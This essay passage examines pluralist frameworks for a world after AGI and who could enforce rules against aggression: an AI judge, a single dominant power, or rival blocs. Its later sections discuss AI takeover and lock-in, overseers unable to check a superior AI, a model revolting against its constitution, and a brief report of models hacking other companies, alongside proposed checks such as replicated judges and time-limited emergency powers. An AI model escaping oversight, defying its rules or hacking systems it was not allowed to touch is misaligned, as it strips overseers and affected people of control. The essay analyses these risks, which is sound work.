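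The Dutch Reformed Political Party (SGP) resembles such a sect in some ways. It has held a handful of seats in the Dutch parliament since 1922. It still upholds a sixteenth-century confession that tells rulers to remove false worship, though the party rejects forcing anyone's conscience. For most of its history it also barred women from standing for office. Balint cites it as a party that the state tolerates without being neutral towards its views, and he expects that the state would judge it differently if it became large. In 2010 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the government had to make the party accept women as candidates. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the party's complaint in 2012, and the party complied the following year. The courts intervened in how the SGP treated its own members but did not act against its aims for the rest of society.

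If a sect with stronger ambitions reached two-fifths of the vote, a government could not decide from the moral premise alone whether to wait for the next election. Somebody would also have to estimate the danger. The sect's members would have no say in choosing the premise, but they could dispute the estimate. They could point to courts they do not control, allies who would desert them, or their own record in the towns they govern, and a judge could see that they were right without sharing their faith.

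## Whom pluralist plans for the world after AGI exclude

A sect that obeys the law until it can win a majority is a problem for democracies, and writers on the distant future face a larger version of it. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, to make someone powerful enough to impose one way of life on everyone. Several of them propose a pluralist framework, a set of common rules under which communities with different values live as they choose, provided they leave the others alone. Such a framework seems to exclude only aggressors, but these writers differ over what counts as aggression, which rights they take for granted and whether they claim to be neutral.

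### Nozick's framework for utopia

The model for these plans comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick argued that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. He admitted that such a state may seem pale and unexciting, so in the last part of the book he presented it as a framework in which people could found communities, recruit members, and leave for better ones. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, calls this a "meta-utopia". A community may abolish private property or build its public life around one form of worship, as long as its members have joined freely. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick allows that his laissez-faire framework might contain no capitalist institutions.

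Nozick's main reason is that people differ so much, and know so little about what would suit them, that nobody could design one best society for all. He asks his readers to imagine cavemen planning together the best possible society for all time. He thinks people will learn more by trying out communities and leaving those that disappoint them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains whom Nozick's framework excludes. Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopians (pages 319–320). Existential utopians want a community only for those it attracts, missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join, and imperialistic utopians would force everyone to join. The framework allows persuasion but not force, so imperialistic utopians will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. Nozick replies, half joking, that one cannot satisfy everybody,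 especially people who will be dissatisfied unless someone else is dissatisfied too.

Nozick wanted this argument to work without the moral case for individual rights he made earlier in the book. But enforcing the framework means stopping imperialists by force, which seems to require a moral reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the reason might concern knowledge instead, because anyone who understands how hard it is to identify a utopia should hesitate to force a guess on others. This is a good reply to a planner who doubts his plan, but not to one who believes that God revealed it to him. The Encyclopedia also suggests that the other communities would discover how to cooperate against the imperialists. They probably would, but Schmitt describes politics in much the same way, as a group uniting against people who threaten its way of life.

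Nozick also defends the minimal state against the charge that it is not neutral (pages 271–273). He argues that a ban on rape benefits women more than men, but a would-be rapist could hardly call it biased, because there is an independent reason for it. But that reason is a moral one, and people disagree far more about property than about rape. Nozick held that redistributive taxation makes those who impose it part-owners of the people they tax (page 172). On that view, a Swede who votes for a national health service is a mild sort of imperialist, because she is forcing others into her pattern of life.

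Max Borders defends the framework in *Subversive Innovation* while openly presuming its values, and he comes close to accepting this result. He speculates that most people who care about politics are imperialistic utopians. His evidence is anecdotal, but he may well be correct if Nozick's list of rights is the standard. Nozick would let the Swede found a tax-funded community with anyone willing to join. In 1978 Nozick pointed out that only about 6 per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, and he suspected that socialists are tempted to use force because they expect few volunteers. A social democrat can answer that a health service will fail if the rich and healthy may leave it. A framework that permitted taxation would exclude far fewer people's aims than Nozick's does, though both would forbid aggression.

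### Carlsmith's paperclip lovers

Clippy is a nickname for an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the story that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, it kills everyone to use their atoms. Many people conclude that it is dangerous because its values differ from ours. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that this treats two fears as one. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain so much power that their preferences, rather than ours, determine what happens to the rest of the universe.

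To separate these fears, Carlsmith imagines a human sect that has existed since the 1960s. Its members are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their money on making paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their backyards. A liberal who tolerates stamp collectors and Mormons has no reason to interfere with them. Carlsmith calls the wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs a "meddling preference".

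The sect's members then come to own more and more capital without cheating anyone, because they are more productive and better organised than other people. Everyone else gets richer too, and keeps a home that is very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race for uninhabited land rather than to being invaded. He denies that it would justify the kind of force people may use against invaders.

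Carlsmith reasons the same way about peaceful AIs that matter morally. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Carlsmith asks why only humans should have a say if they already share the world with such AIs. He argues that different values alone are no reason to leave the AIs out, since the same reasoning would exclude many humans.

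Carlsmith declines to call liberalism a fully "neutral arbiter". He writes that liberals take a stand and that drawing the lines probably requires specific human values, so the accusation that liberals disguise a decision as impartiality does not apply to him. He also has a reason to exclude as few people as possible, since the more differences in values people treat as grounds for coercion, the more they must either fight or make everyone alike. This is a strong argument for leaving the paperclip lovers alone, but it does not determine where one person's property ends and another's begins. Carlsmith acknowledges this and asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory and whether the state may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who prefer staples.

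### Spheres of freedom and a federation of worlds

*The technology of liberalism*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, builds on Carlsmith's distinction. The essay's rule is that everyone gets a sphere of freedom, which includes their body and property, and may do anything that leaves other people's spheres intact. The writer expects AI to increase people's power to reshape the world faster than it increases their ability to protect themselves. The essay therefore recommends technologies that help people keep others out or depend on them less, such as encryption, vaccines and home batteries.

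It compares liberals to plumbers, who install the pipes and leave the household to decide what runs through them, but it heavily qualifies the neutrality this suggests. Some things people do within their own spheres may be too bad to tolerate. New technology can make an old right dangerous, so fixing rights forever would lock in one set of values. And if some ways of life are better than others at gaining power, they will gradually take control of a society that permits everything.

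Goldstein and Salib set out the most detailed plan, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They argue that markets and democracy should govern the far future, even if people and AIs settle much of the reachable universe. They imagine federations within federations, with larger federations imposing weaker requirements. A planet might have a detailed legal code, while the widest federation would have only the "basic constitutional ground rules" that peaceful relations require. In this plan, large regions have agreed to these rules, which implies that others have not. Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the federation would treat those others.

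They defend liberalism as likely to produce more welfare than any alternative, and do not claim that it is neutral. In their economic arguments, welfare means satisfied preferences. They acknowledge that this standard is contested, since people who value pleasure, art or friendship for its own sake may judge the same markets differently.

Goldstein and Salib's plan also restricts some agents who have attacked nobody. Copying an AI is cheap, so in a country with ten million human voters, anyone who could afford to run eleven million loyal AIs would win every election if each AI had a vote. They list several possible remedies. The law could deny the vote to AIs that only do what their owners tell them, cap the AIs' total share of the vote, or limit their reproduction. It could also require new AIs to be given randomly varied opinions or basic liberal values.

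They argue that everyone has reason to accept such rules, because buying elections would destroy democracy for all. This argument is persuasive for a cap on votes but less so for installed values, since a cap would already prevent the fraud. Democratic schools also teach liberal values, but their pupils can reject those values.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

Goldstein and Salib also criticise the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants to postpone the choice of a final utopia. In *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes that society aim for an intermediate state from which it could steer itself towards a wonderful future. This state would have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe and better ways of making collective decisions. Goldstein and Salib quote his more formal definition, which counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best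 feasible outcome.

Goldstein and Salib worry that this threshold could favour a coup. Suppose a small group with good morals has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power and creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum, while liberal institutions are certain to produce one worth 45 per cent. If a failed coup is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it is the only way to reach viatopia. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts against MacAskill only if he wants people to maximise their chance of crossing the threshold, which the definition does not imply. Anyone who cares about expected value, as the definition suggests he does, would choose the liberal institutions. Goldstein and Salib say they are not certain which choice viatopia favours.

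Goldstein and Salib have a stronger objection to the "long reflection", a period proposed by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could work out what is valuable. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. Goldstein and Salib argue that at 3 per cent growth the economy would be more than 350 times larger after 200 years, so a society could pause for that long only by blocking growth. Their conclusion goes too far, because a society could keep growing while forbidding only the irreversible steps. But a long reflection would still have to stop people who want to leave for another star, even though they are attacking nobody.

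MacAskill recognised part of the problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wrote that a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He called this the "lock-in paradox" and compared it to the paradox of tolerance. Like Carlsmith, he does not claim that such a society would be neutral.

The plans that offer a framework of rules differ most in the rights they assume:

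| Plan | Whom it excludes | Rights it assumes | Claim to neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Those who force others into their pattern of life | Life, liberty, property, contract and exit | Among all utopias that people join freely |
| Carlsmith | Those who kill, steal, enslave or torture | Bodily safety and property, with disputed edges | Expressly not full neutrality |
| No Set Gauge | Those who invade another's sphere | Body and property, open to revision | About what people do within their spheres |
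| Goldstein and Salib | Not specified for the widest federation | Property, contract, speech and voting | None, since the argument is about welfare |

### Children inside a community

A settlement might live by a strict faith and trade peacefully with its neighbours, while parents there teach their children nothing about the outside world and beat those who ask about it. If the framework requires communities to leave one another alone, the settlement complies and inspectors who enter it are the aggressors, but if it protects persons, the parents are. Someone therefore has to decide whether the framework protects communities or persons before anyone can apply it.

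Nozick and Carlsmith both put individuals before communities. Carlsmith writes that nobody may torture a child, even in their own living room with the blinds drawn. Nozick relies mainly on the right to leave a community, but children cannot leave for one they have never heard of. He acknowledges that someone must make sure they learn about the alternatives (page 330), but leaves open how.

Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* proposes that neglected children sue their parents or the community's leaders once they grow up. Its author expects serious neglect to be rare, because even an isolated community needs marketable skills to buy medicine. Relying on lawsuits would also keep officials from prescribing one education for everybody. But compensation at eighteen does not undo the neglect, and the most neglected children are the least likely to know that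 courts exist. The author also suggests that a relative might sue earlier, which would help at least those children who have a relative outside the settlement.

Most of the argument against liberal neutrality applies here. The framework excludes a way of raising children because it treats children as persons with claims against their parents. The parents reject this, and some official has to decide when discipline becomes abuse. But it doesn't follow that only the official's power matters. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, partly because the Amish taught them to support themselves. Justice Douglas objected that the Court should have asked the children what they wanted. The Court and Douglas both gave relevant reasons, none of which would have excused beatings.

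Pluralists would be hiding a decision if they claimed that their framework regulated only relations between communities and then sent inspectors into those communities, but not if they openly promised to protect every person.

### Minds on a private computer

With digital minds, it may be unclear whether there is a victim. Suppose a man runs a program at home that simulates a thousand people and makes them beg for mercy. If they can suffer, he is torturing them, but otherwise he is playing an ugly game with his own property, and police who seize his computer are intruding on his private sphere. Carlsmith thinks the ban on abusing children at home should extend to digital minds. No Set Gauge uses the same case to show how technology changes what a right permits, since giving everyone a lot of computing power may be harmless today but dangerous once people can simulate minds.

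The rule against aggression therefore needs an account of who can be a victim. Carlsmith doubts that our present idea of consciousness is sound enough to support the obvious answer, which is anyone who can feel. He tentatively suggests that how far a system pursues goals and how sophisticated its thinking is may also matter, and he would err on the side of caution. That is sensible where caution requires little sacrifice. A ban on tormenting simulated people for fun, for example, would deprive hardly anyone of anything valuable. Giving rights to every program that might be a mind would be a much greater sacrifice, because nobody could then safely delete one.

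Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights and duties to AIs that have their own goals, so that they have an incentive to behave well. One advantage of this proposal is that nobody needs to know whether an AI is conscious. But it mainly helps AIs that can make contracts and go to court, and a simulated victim on a private computer can do neither. Encryption makes this worse because, as one reader of *The technology of liberalism* objected, it could conceal the mass torture of simulated beings as easily as it protects honest people's secrets.

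The claim that those with power simply decide is more plausible for machines than for children. Nobody seriously doubts that a beaten child is in pain, but the evidence about machine consciousness is poor, and only the owners of the computers can vote, not the programs. A legislature could easily treat the answer that suits its constituents as knowledge. Even so, whether machines are conscious is a factual question that better evidence might help to settle, so a law made in ignorance can be cautious or reckless, and later legislators can correct it.

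### Galaxies that nobody owns

Suppose an expedition's probe reaches an empty galaxy, broadcasts a claim to all of it and builds nothing. A century later, another expedition arrives and starts mining. Nobody can tell who is trespassing until somebody decides how ownership begins, as with the settler who fenced an empty valley.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to appropriate outer space or any celestial body. But MacAskill fears that in practice the rule will be "seizers keepers", and the first country or company to grab resources will hold them indefinitely. He and Fin Moorhouse have raised several alternatives without endorsing them, including collective ownership, a ban on development, and equal shares for all present and future people. Under any of these, the probe's owners would not acquire the galaxy through its broadcast.

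Nozick adapted his test from John Locke, who thought that people who take land from the common stock should leave enough, and as good, for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's version concerns welfare and is easy to satisfy. Latecomers can complain only if other people's acquisitions leave them worse off on balance, probably compared with a world where everything had stayed in common. Nobody now benefits from distant galaxies, so someone who claimed all of them would pass easily. The same person would fail a test that required leaving as many galaxies for others, so the choice of test would determine who owns most of the universe.

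Goldstein and Salib think the initial division matters less than it seems, because owners trade. Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller had enormous early advantages in steel and oil, yet neither man's company dominates world markets today. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that groups which all want as much of the universe as possible would have nothing to exchange. Goldstein and Salib answer that one group might build better engines and another better computers, and that both would gain from trading because every year of delay puts more of the universe beyond reach.

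This is a good answer to the worry that first claimants would leave their galaxies unused, but it does not show that their claims are fair. Goldstein and Salib themselves write that where bargaining is easy, the remaining question is largely who owns what at the start. Latecomers may eventually get a galaxy, but they will have to buy it from whoever sent the first probe.

### A peaceful group that comes to own half of everything

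Carlsmith gives no figures for the rise of his paperclip lovers, but even a modest advantage in growth would eventually give them half of all resources. Suppose they start with 1 per cent and their holdings grow by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else's grow by 1 per cent. The ratio of their holdings to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and is multiplied each year by 1.03/1.01, or about 1.02. They own half of everything when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.01), or about 234 years.

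| Years | The group's share | Everyone else's holdings, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 time |
| 100 | 7% | 2.7 times |
| 200 | 34% | 7.3 times |
| 234 | 50% | 10 times |
| 346 | 90% | 31 times |

If AI made growth ten times faster for both, at 30 and 10 per cent a year, the group would own half in less than 28 years. Few groups could keep such a lead for long, but the Amish in North America have done so in population growth. They have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000, or roughly 3.5 per cent a year, mainly by having large families. The population around them has grown much more slowly, and hardly anyone regards the Amish as a threat.

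The rule against aggressors permits the whole process, because the paperclip lovers take nothing from anyone. By the time they own half of everything, the others have about ten times as much as they began with, so Nozick's test for first claims is unlikely to stop them either. Anyone who wants to stop them needs a further value judgement, perhaps that joy matters more than paperclips, or that no single group should control most of the future.

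But letting them continue is also a choice. The police guard the group's warehouses, the courts enforce its contracts, and the legislature decides how to tax its wealth. Once the group owned half, a yearly tax of about 1 per cent on its holdings, paid out to everyone else, would keep its share from growing. Legislators who know this and decline to impose the tax have decided that the group's property rights matter more than what becomes of the universe. They may be right, but the rule against aggression does not settle that question.

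Carlsmith also stipulates that the paperclip lovers will respect other people's rights forever. In practice, nobody could be sure of this. *The technology of liberalism* warns that free competition may let some people gain enough power to invade everyone else's sphere. A group that owned half of everything might also have a majority of the votes, and could then lawfully repeal the levy and other people's rights.

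### What defenders can answer

Defenders can accept most of this and keep their plans. Carlsmith already acknowledges that the framework takes a stand, and Nozick's followers could acknowledge this too, as Borders does. Like the federation of river towns, defenders could still claim to be neutral among the communities they admit.

They can also point out that limiting someone's wealth does not make that person an enemy. A parliament that taxes the paperclip lovers leaves them their homes, their votes and most of their paperclips, so they remain adversaries in Mouffe's sense rather than enemies. Goldstein and Salib can rely on taxes and on competition law, which the United States used to break up Standard Oil. Nozick cannot easily do the same, because he rejected redistributive taxes. Of the four plans, his gives other people the fewest lawful ways to respond to great wealth.

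A pluralist order could defend a limit on growth without deciding whose values are best. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests that international rules might keep any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law keeps one company from dominating a market. Such a rule would apply to a country of paperclip lovers just as it would to any other. It would still burden ways of life that grow quickly, such as those that encourage large families, and it would restrict countries that had attacked nobody. Its supporters would have to argue that the danger of domination justifies these restrictions.

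The strongest reason not to go further is what might happen to everyone else. If a majority may stop peaceful people because it thinks they are wasting their resources, it may stop the stamp collectors and the Mormons too. Carlsmith would tolerate a good deal of waste to avoid this. But he does not think respect for boundaries is enough for a good future, because people could respect every boundary in a world without love or joy. People who care about such things therefore need enough power to preserve them, which they can seek by working, trading and persuading others. They would do well to start early, because a limit on any group's share needs someone able to enforce it, and that becomes harder once the group owns half of everything.

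## Who would enforce the exclusion after AGI

A rule against aggression has little effect unless someone can decide who has broken it and enforce that decision. After AGI, this role could fall to an impartial AI, a single dominant power, or several powers with no judge above them. The river towns could similarly install a machine to rule on broken dams, submit to the strongest town, or arm themselves and watch one another.

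### The search for neutral ground

An AI judge would have no relatives in the upstream town and no farmland that needed the water. People hoped technology could settle what they could not even before AI, and Schmitt attacked an early version of that hope in a 1929 lecture, *The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations*. He described four centuries in which Europeans kept looking for a subject they could discuss without fighting. After the religious wars of the sixteenth century, leading thinkers turned from theology to metaphysics and natural science, hoping to find a "natural" morality and law that everyone could accept. Their successors turned to moral education in the eighteenth century, economics in the nineteenth and technology in the twentieth. Each time, they expected the older disputes to settle themselves once the new subject was in order. In an economic age, for example, people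 think moral and social questions will disappear if society produces and distributes goods properly (page 86).

In Schmitt's account, Europeans kept moving to new neutral ground, and each one soon became another battlefield (page 90). Sixteenth-century rulers claimed the right to choose the religion of their territory. Later Europeans fought over which nation a territory belonged to, and by 1929 over its economic system, since no state could be both capitalist and communist (pages 87–88). Schmitt does not offer this as a law of history, and he allows that people at different stages may live side by side, even in one family (pages 82–83). But he says little about what each move achieved. Most Europeans stopped killing one another over the sacraments, and they did not start again when later wars broke out over frontiers or coal.

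Technology seemed to end the search for neutral ground, because people can use it whatever they believe. A post office delivers parcels regardless of what is in them. For that reason, Schmitt argued, technology is not neutral. Anyone can use it as a weapon, and the technology itself does not determine how it should be used (page 91). The printing press had led to a free press, but in his time monopolies ran radio broadcasting and censors controlled film (page 92). He concluded that the meaning of the new technology would depend on which kind of politics proved strong enough to master it (page 95).

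Schmitt claimed that no decision follows from technology. Taken literally, this is false of AI. Unlike a radio transmitter, which broadcasts any message, an AI judge can refuse its owner's request and reach a verdict. But the verdict depends on the rule the judge applies, the cases its developers trained it on and the evidence it receives, all of which people choose.

During a drought in 1879, farmers in Colorado tore out part of a dam that a ditch company was using to divert water upstream of them. The company sued and won in the state's supreme court in 1882, because in Colorado the first person to put water to use has the better right to it. The farmers would have had a much stronger case in most eastern states, where the law favoured people who owned land along the stream. An AI trained on Colorado's decisions and another trained on Vermont's might both be consistent and still blame different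 sides.

Consistency is still worth having. The towns could give an AI judge ten thousand invented disputes, swap the names of the towns in each, and see whether any verdict changed. They could not test a human judge this way. The test would expose favouritism towards a particular town, but not a rule that always favours whoever built first. Schmitt's argument therefore applies to the AI judge in a weaker form, because the judge could be neutral among towns that had agreed on a rule but could not make the choice of rule neutral.

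### Constitutions for AI

Developers already write rules for their models. Anthropic calls the document it wrote for its model Claude a constitution, and *AI and Constitutive Power*, an essay in Naked Punch, analyzes it as one. The essay draws on the German philosopher Walter Benjamin, who argued that people who found a legal order draw its frontiers by violence and secure power above all. It also draws on the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who built on Schmitt's account of the exception and distinguished constitutive power, which establishes or suspends a legal order, from the constituted power of officials who act under it. On this reading, Anthropic exercised constitutive power over its model, and the constitution cannot justify the act of imposing it.

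The same is true of every founding document. The Basic Law cannot establish that anyone had the right to enact it, but the justification may come from elsewhere. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic traced its authority over the model to existing laws and norms, which make the company responsible for it, and claimed no special wisdom. A legislature can change those laws, so Anthropic is not a sovereign in Schmitt's sense. An AI that judged the whole world might have no legislature above it, and the essay's point would then be much more serious.

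Naked Punch also argues that such a constitution is fragile, because a capable enough model could revolt against it, as peoples have revolted against theirs. The argument about founding does not show that it is fragile. A blueprint cannot justify building a bridge, yet the bridge may stand for centuries. Whether a model keeps to its constitution depends on how well the training worked and on what other people do to the model. The essay has better evidence in its notes, which record that OpenAI and Meta both reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked into other companies. A judge with the same faults could become an aggressor without being ordered to.

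OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, shows more plainly who sets the limits. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

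This is a reasonable way to run a commercial product, and OpenAI does not propose to judge wars with it. But if two users disagreed about whether a dam was an attack, a model that tried to minimise harm would need a standard for whose harm counted and how much. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that more people can "help shape", but somebody else may still have the final say on the rules those people help to shape. If the towns wanted a common judge, they would have to share the final say, for instance by requiring most of them to approve any new rule or retraining. They would also have to keep a public record of each change. Otherwise their grandchildren might mistake the judge's rule for a purely technical matter, which Mouffe would call a hegemony.

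### Whether people could check the judge

People who have the right to overrule a judge may still not know when to use it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors, see whether prices are rising and appoint somebody else. One check can fail while the others hold. Rost thinks that if an AI far surpassed its overseers, all the checks would fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the AI has done.

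Rost distinguishes two reasons people might not understand a verdict. The reasoning may be opaque, in which case better tools for examining AI systems could help. Or it may be incomprehensible, so that people could not follow it even with full access. Citizens would then have no way to tell whether the judge's reasons were ones they could accept.

This is less of a problem for findings of aggression than for running an economy. People who could never have worked out who sabotaged a power station may still check the access logs, payments and witnesses that an AI identifies. This works only if the judge does not also control the logs, so the towns would be wise to keep their own. People can also follow questions about who owned the meadow as easily when an AI raises them as when a person does.

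However, the judge's task is likely to grow. According to Rost, a limited authority expands because legislatures give it more work when it does well, because it acts beyond its mandate in a crisis and people approve afterwards, and because the limits of its task are vague from the start. An AI that had successfully punished attacks for ten years might get the job of preventing them, and then of inspecting every workshop where someone could build a weapon. Each step might be sensible, and every town might vote for it, but the judge would end up knowing far more about the towns than they knew about it.

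### A single dominant power

Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power as well as on laws. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. According to a common argument, superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would by default end this balance even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. If the director of a state laboratory built the first one and decided to keep it, parliament could order the director to hand it over and the president could send troops, but the director could ignore the order and defeat the troops. On this view, it would matter little whether the laboratory belonged to a democracy or a dictatorship, because other people would keep their freedom only as long as the director chose.

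One reply is that many developers in rival countries are competing, so none may ever get that far ahead. Another is that military superiority isn't enough to govern a country. The United States had much better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but the governments it supported there still fell. Ruling a country takes the cooperation of a great many people, so Schmitt was wrong to think that every state has a sovereign who can act alone. But this second reply is much weaker if AIs can do the work of soldiers and officials, because AGI might then create such a sovereign.

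The balance might survive if progress were gradual and control of AI were widespread, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of its predecessor. Or the AI might refuse orders to violate people's liberties. It would then have to refuse its own developers too, and if they had described those liberties badly, they could not correct the mistake.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how long one set of values could stay in control. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want something else. AGI systems need not die, and an institution could store exact copies of its goals and use them to detect any drift. They conclude that it is technically feasible for a dominant institution, with plenty of AGI and uncontested economic and military power, to pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps far longer,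 though they do not predict that this will happen. They suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to create such an institution and let it defend itself.

Such an institution could punish every attack, which no court has managed, but it could also preserve a bad definition of "attack". If its founders had decided that broadcasting a claim to a galaxy was enough to own it, anyone who mined there a million years later would still count as a trespasser.

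Goldstein and Salib reply that the important question is how a dominant institution could arise, since none has ever existed. Elections, divided powers and individual rights help prevent one, and participants in a liberal system count on that. Goldstein and Salib therefore see no clear reason why the many groups in such a system would consent to one. Groups that want to bind themselves can already use contracts, elections and legislation, which vary in strength and duration, so it is not obvious why they would prefer a bargain that nobody could undo.

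The history of atomic weapons gives this reply some support. In 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the world, and the monopoly ended in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

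But Goldstein and Salib's reply covers only dominance by consent, so it doesn't apply to the director of the laboratory, who acts without anyone's consent. Governments might also consent out of fear. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that a state may attack a growing rival even when both would be better off with a deal, because the rival cannot commit itself not to exploit its strength later. AIs that both sides trusted to enforce a treaty could solve this problem, so two blocs close to war might want the kind of unbreakable bargain that Goldstein and Salib find puzzling. A treaty that lapsed after thirty years unless both sides renewed it would be safer in that it need not be permanent, but well before the deadline each side would start worrying about what the other might do if it lapsed.

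Goldstein and Salib add that locked-in values need not ruin the future, because markets can serve even selfish people well. But a group that the dominant institution has wrongly called an aggressor and shut out of the market would gain little from this.

### Several powers and no common judge

In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt asked who would receive the frightening power of a worldwide economic and technical organisation. He rejected the answer that things would run themselves (page 57). He called the political world a "pluriverse", with several powers and no authority above them, because a political community can exist only alongside others that might become its enemies (page 53). In a 1955 essay on the new order of the earth, he considered what might follow the Cold War. The winner might rule the world, the United States might take over Britain's old role of managing the balance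 of power, or, as he preferred, several large regions might balance one another.

Mouffe defends a similar idea in *On the Political*. She thinks a single world order would in practice impose a Western model and the dominance of one power, even if its supporters intended it to be democratic. People who rejected it would have no legitimate way to oppose it, and some would turn to violence. She argues instead for a multipolar world, in which regional poles have their own institutions and interpretations of democracy and human rights. The poles would still have conflicts, but she expects fewer of these to become conflicts between enemies.

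Mouffe's theory of adversaries gives little support to this expectation, because regional poles need not share the principles and institutions that adversaries inside a democracy have in common. That leaves only the balance of power to support it, and in 1914 a balance among European powers ended in a world war. Mouffe is more convincing about the danger of a world with only one power, and that argument does not depend on her theory of adversaries.

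A balance between regions also does not protect dissenters within them. In 1956 Hungary's government left the Soviet alliance, declared itself neutral and appealed to the UN. Soviet troops crushed the uprising, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution and ignored the General Assembly's demand that it withdraw. In 1965 the United States sent marines to the Dominican Republic, partly to prevent a communist government there. In both cases the rival superpower protested but sent no troops. That restraint may have prevented a nuclear war, but it left the leading state of each bloc free to decide who was the aggressor within its own bloc. Schmitt's ban on intervention by outside powers would make this practice a rule.

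Even so, about 200,000 Hungarians escaped to the West, which they could not have done if one power had ruled everywhere. AGI could make escape harder and war more tempting. Fewer people would escape a bloc whose AIs watched every border, and a bloc falling behind might attack before its rival's lead became decisive. Countries without powerful AI of their own would probably have to join a bloc, whether or not they shared its values.

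### When the judge is the aggressor

The three arrangements differ less in how well they would handle an easy case than in what people could do about a wrong or dishonest finding:

| Who judges | Who can contest a finding of aggression | Who can reverse it | If the judge is the aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI judge | Anyone with a right to a hearing and the means to check the evidence | Those who can amend its rule, retrain it or appoint a court above it | People must still be able to switch it off or disobey it |
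| A dominant power | Those it is willing to hear | Only the dominant power | Nobody can stop it |
| Several powers | The other powers, and dissenters at their own risk | Each power for itself, with no final ruling | Other powers can resist at the risk of war, but rarely inside the aggressor's bloc |

A dominant power does worst on all three counts, unless it is and remains exceptionally good. Whether an AI judge is better than several powers depends on who controls the judge. Suppose the upstream town houses the judge's computers, diverts the river, and orders its technicians to alter the register of water rights. An honest AI might rule against the town when a frightened human judge might not dare to, but the technicians could retrain it within months.

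The towns could make this harder by keeping a copy of the judge in each town and recognising a verdict only if most of the copies agreed. Tampering with one copy would then show up as a disagreement. But every copy would share any fault in the original training, so the towns might also want judges that different developers had trained separately. Rost likewise suggests that several systems could check one another. Judges with different training would sometimes disagree about hard cases such as the dam, and the towns could use these disagreements to find the cases they had left unsettled when they agreed on the rule.

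Goldstein and Salib discuss a proposal in which a superintelligent AI would work out what is valuable and society would obey. They prefer to let the AI defend its conclusions in public, without any special power to impose them. An AI judge could likewise present its evidence to a court whose members came from several towns, and leave the decision to them.

Speed is the main difficulty, since an attack by machines might be over before the court could meet. The AI would therefore need some power to act at once, for instance to disable weapons for three days, after which the measure would lapse unless the court extended it. The time limit would reduce the advantage, seen in Weimar, of enforcing an order before any court can rule on it. Rome similarly gave its dictators emergency powers for at most six months, and Rost recounts that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks the arrangement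 worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans and had to answer to them afterwards. An AI with a decisive advantage might not have to answer to anyone.

A time limit will therefore protect the towns only if they can enforce it against the judge, which means keeping some weapons and computers outside its control. Towns could then defy correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and some aggressors would escape punishment. The towns could reduce this risk by dividing the weapons and computers among themselves, so that no town could hold out alone but most of them together could overrule the judge. If most of the towns joined in robbing a neighbour, the judge could still report the robbery publicly, but it could not stop them.
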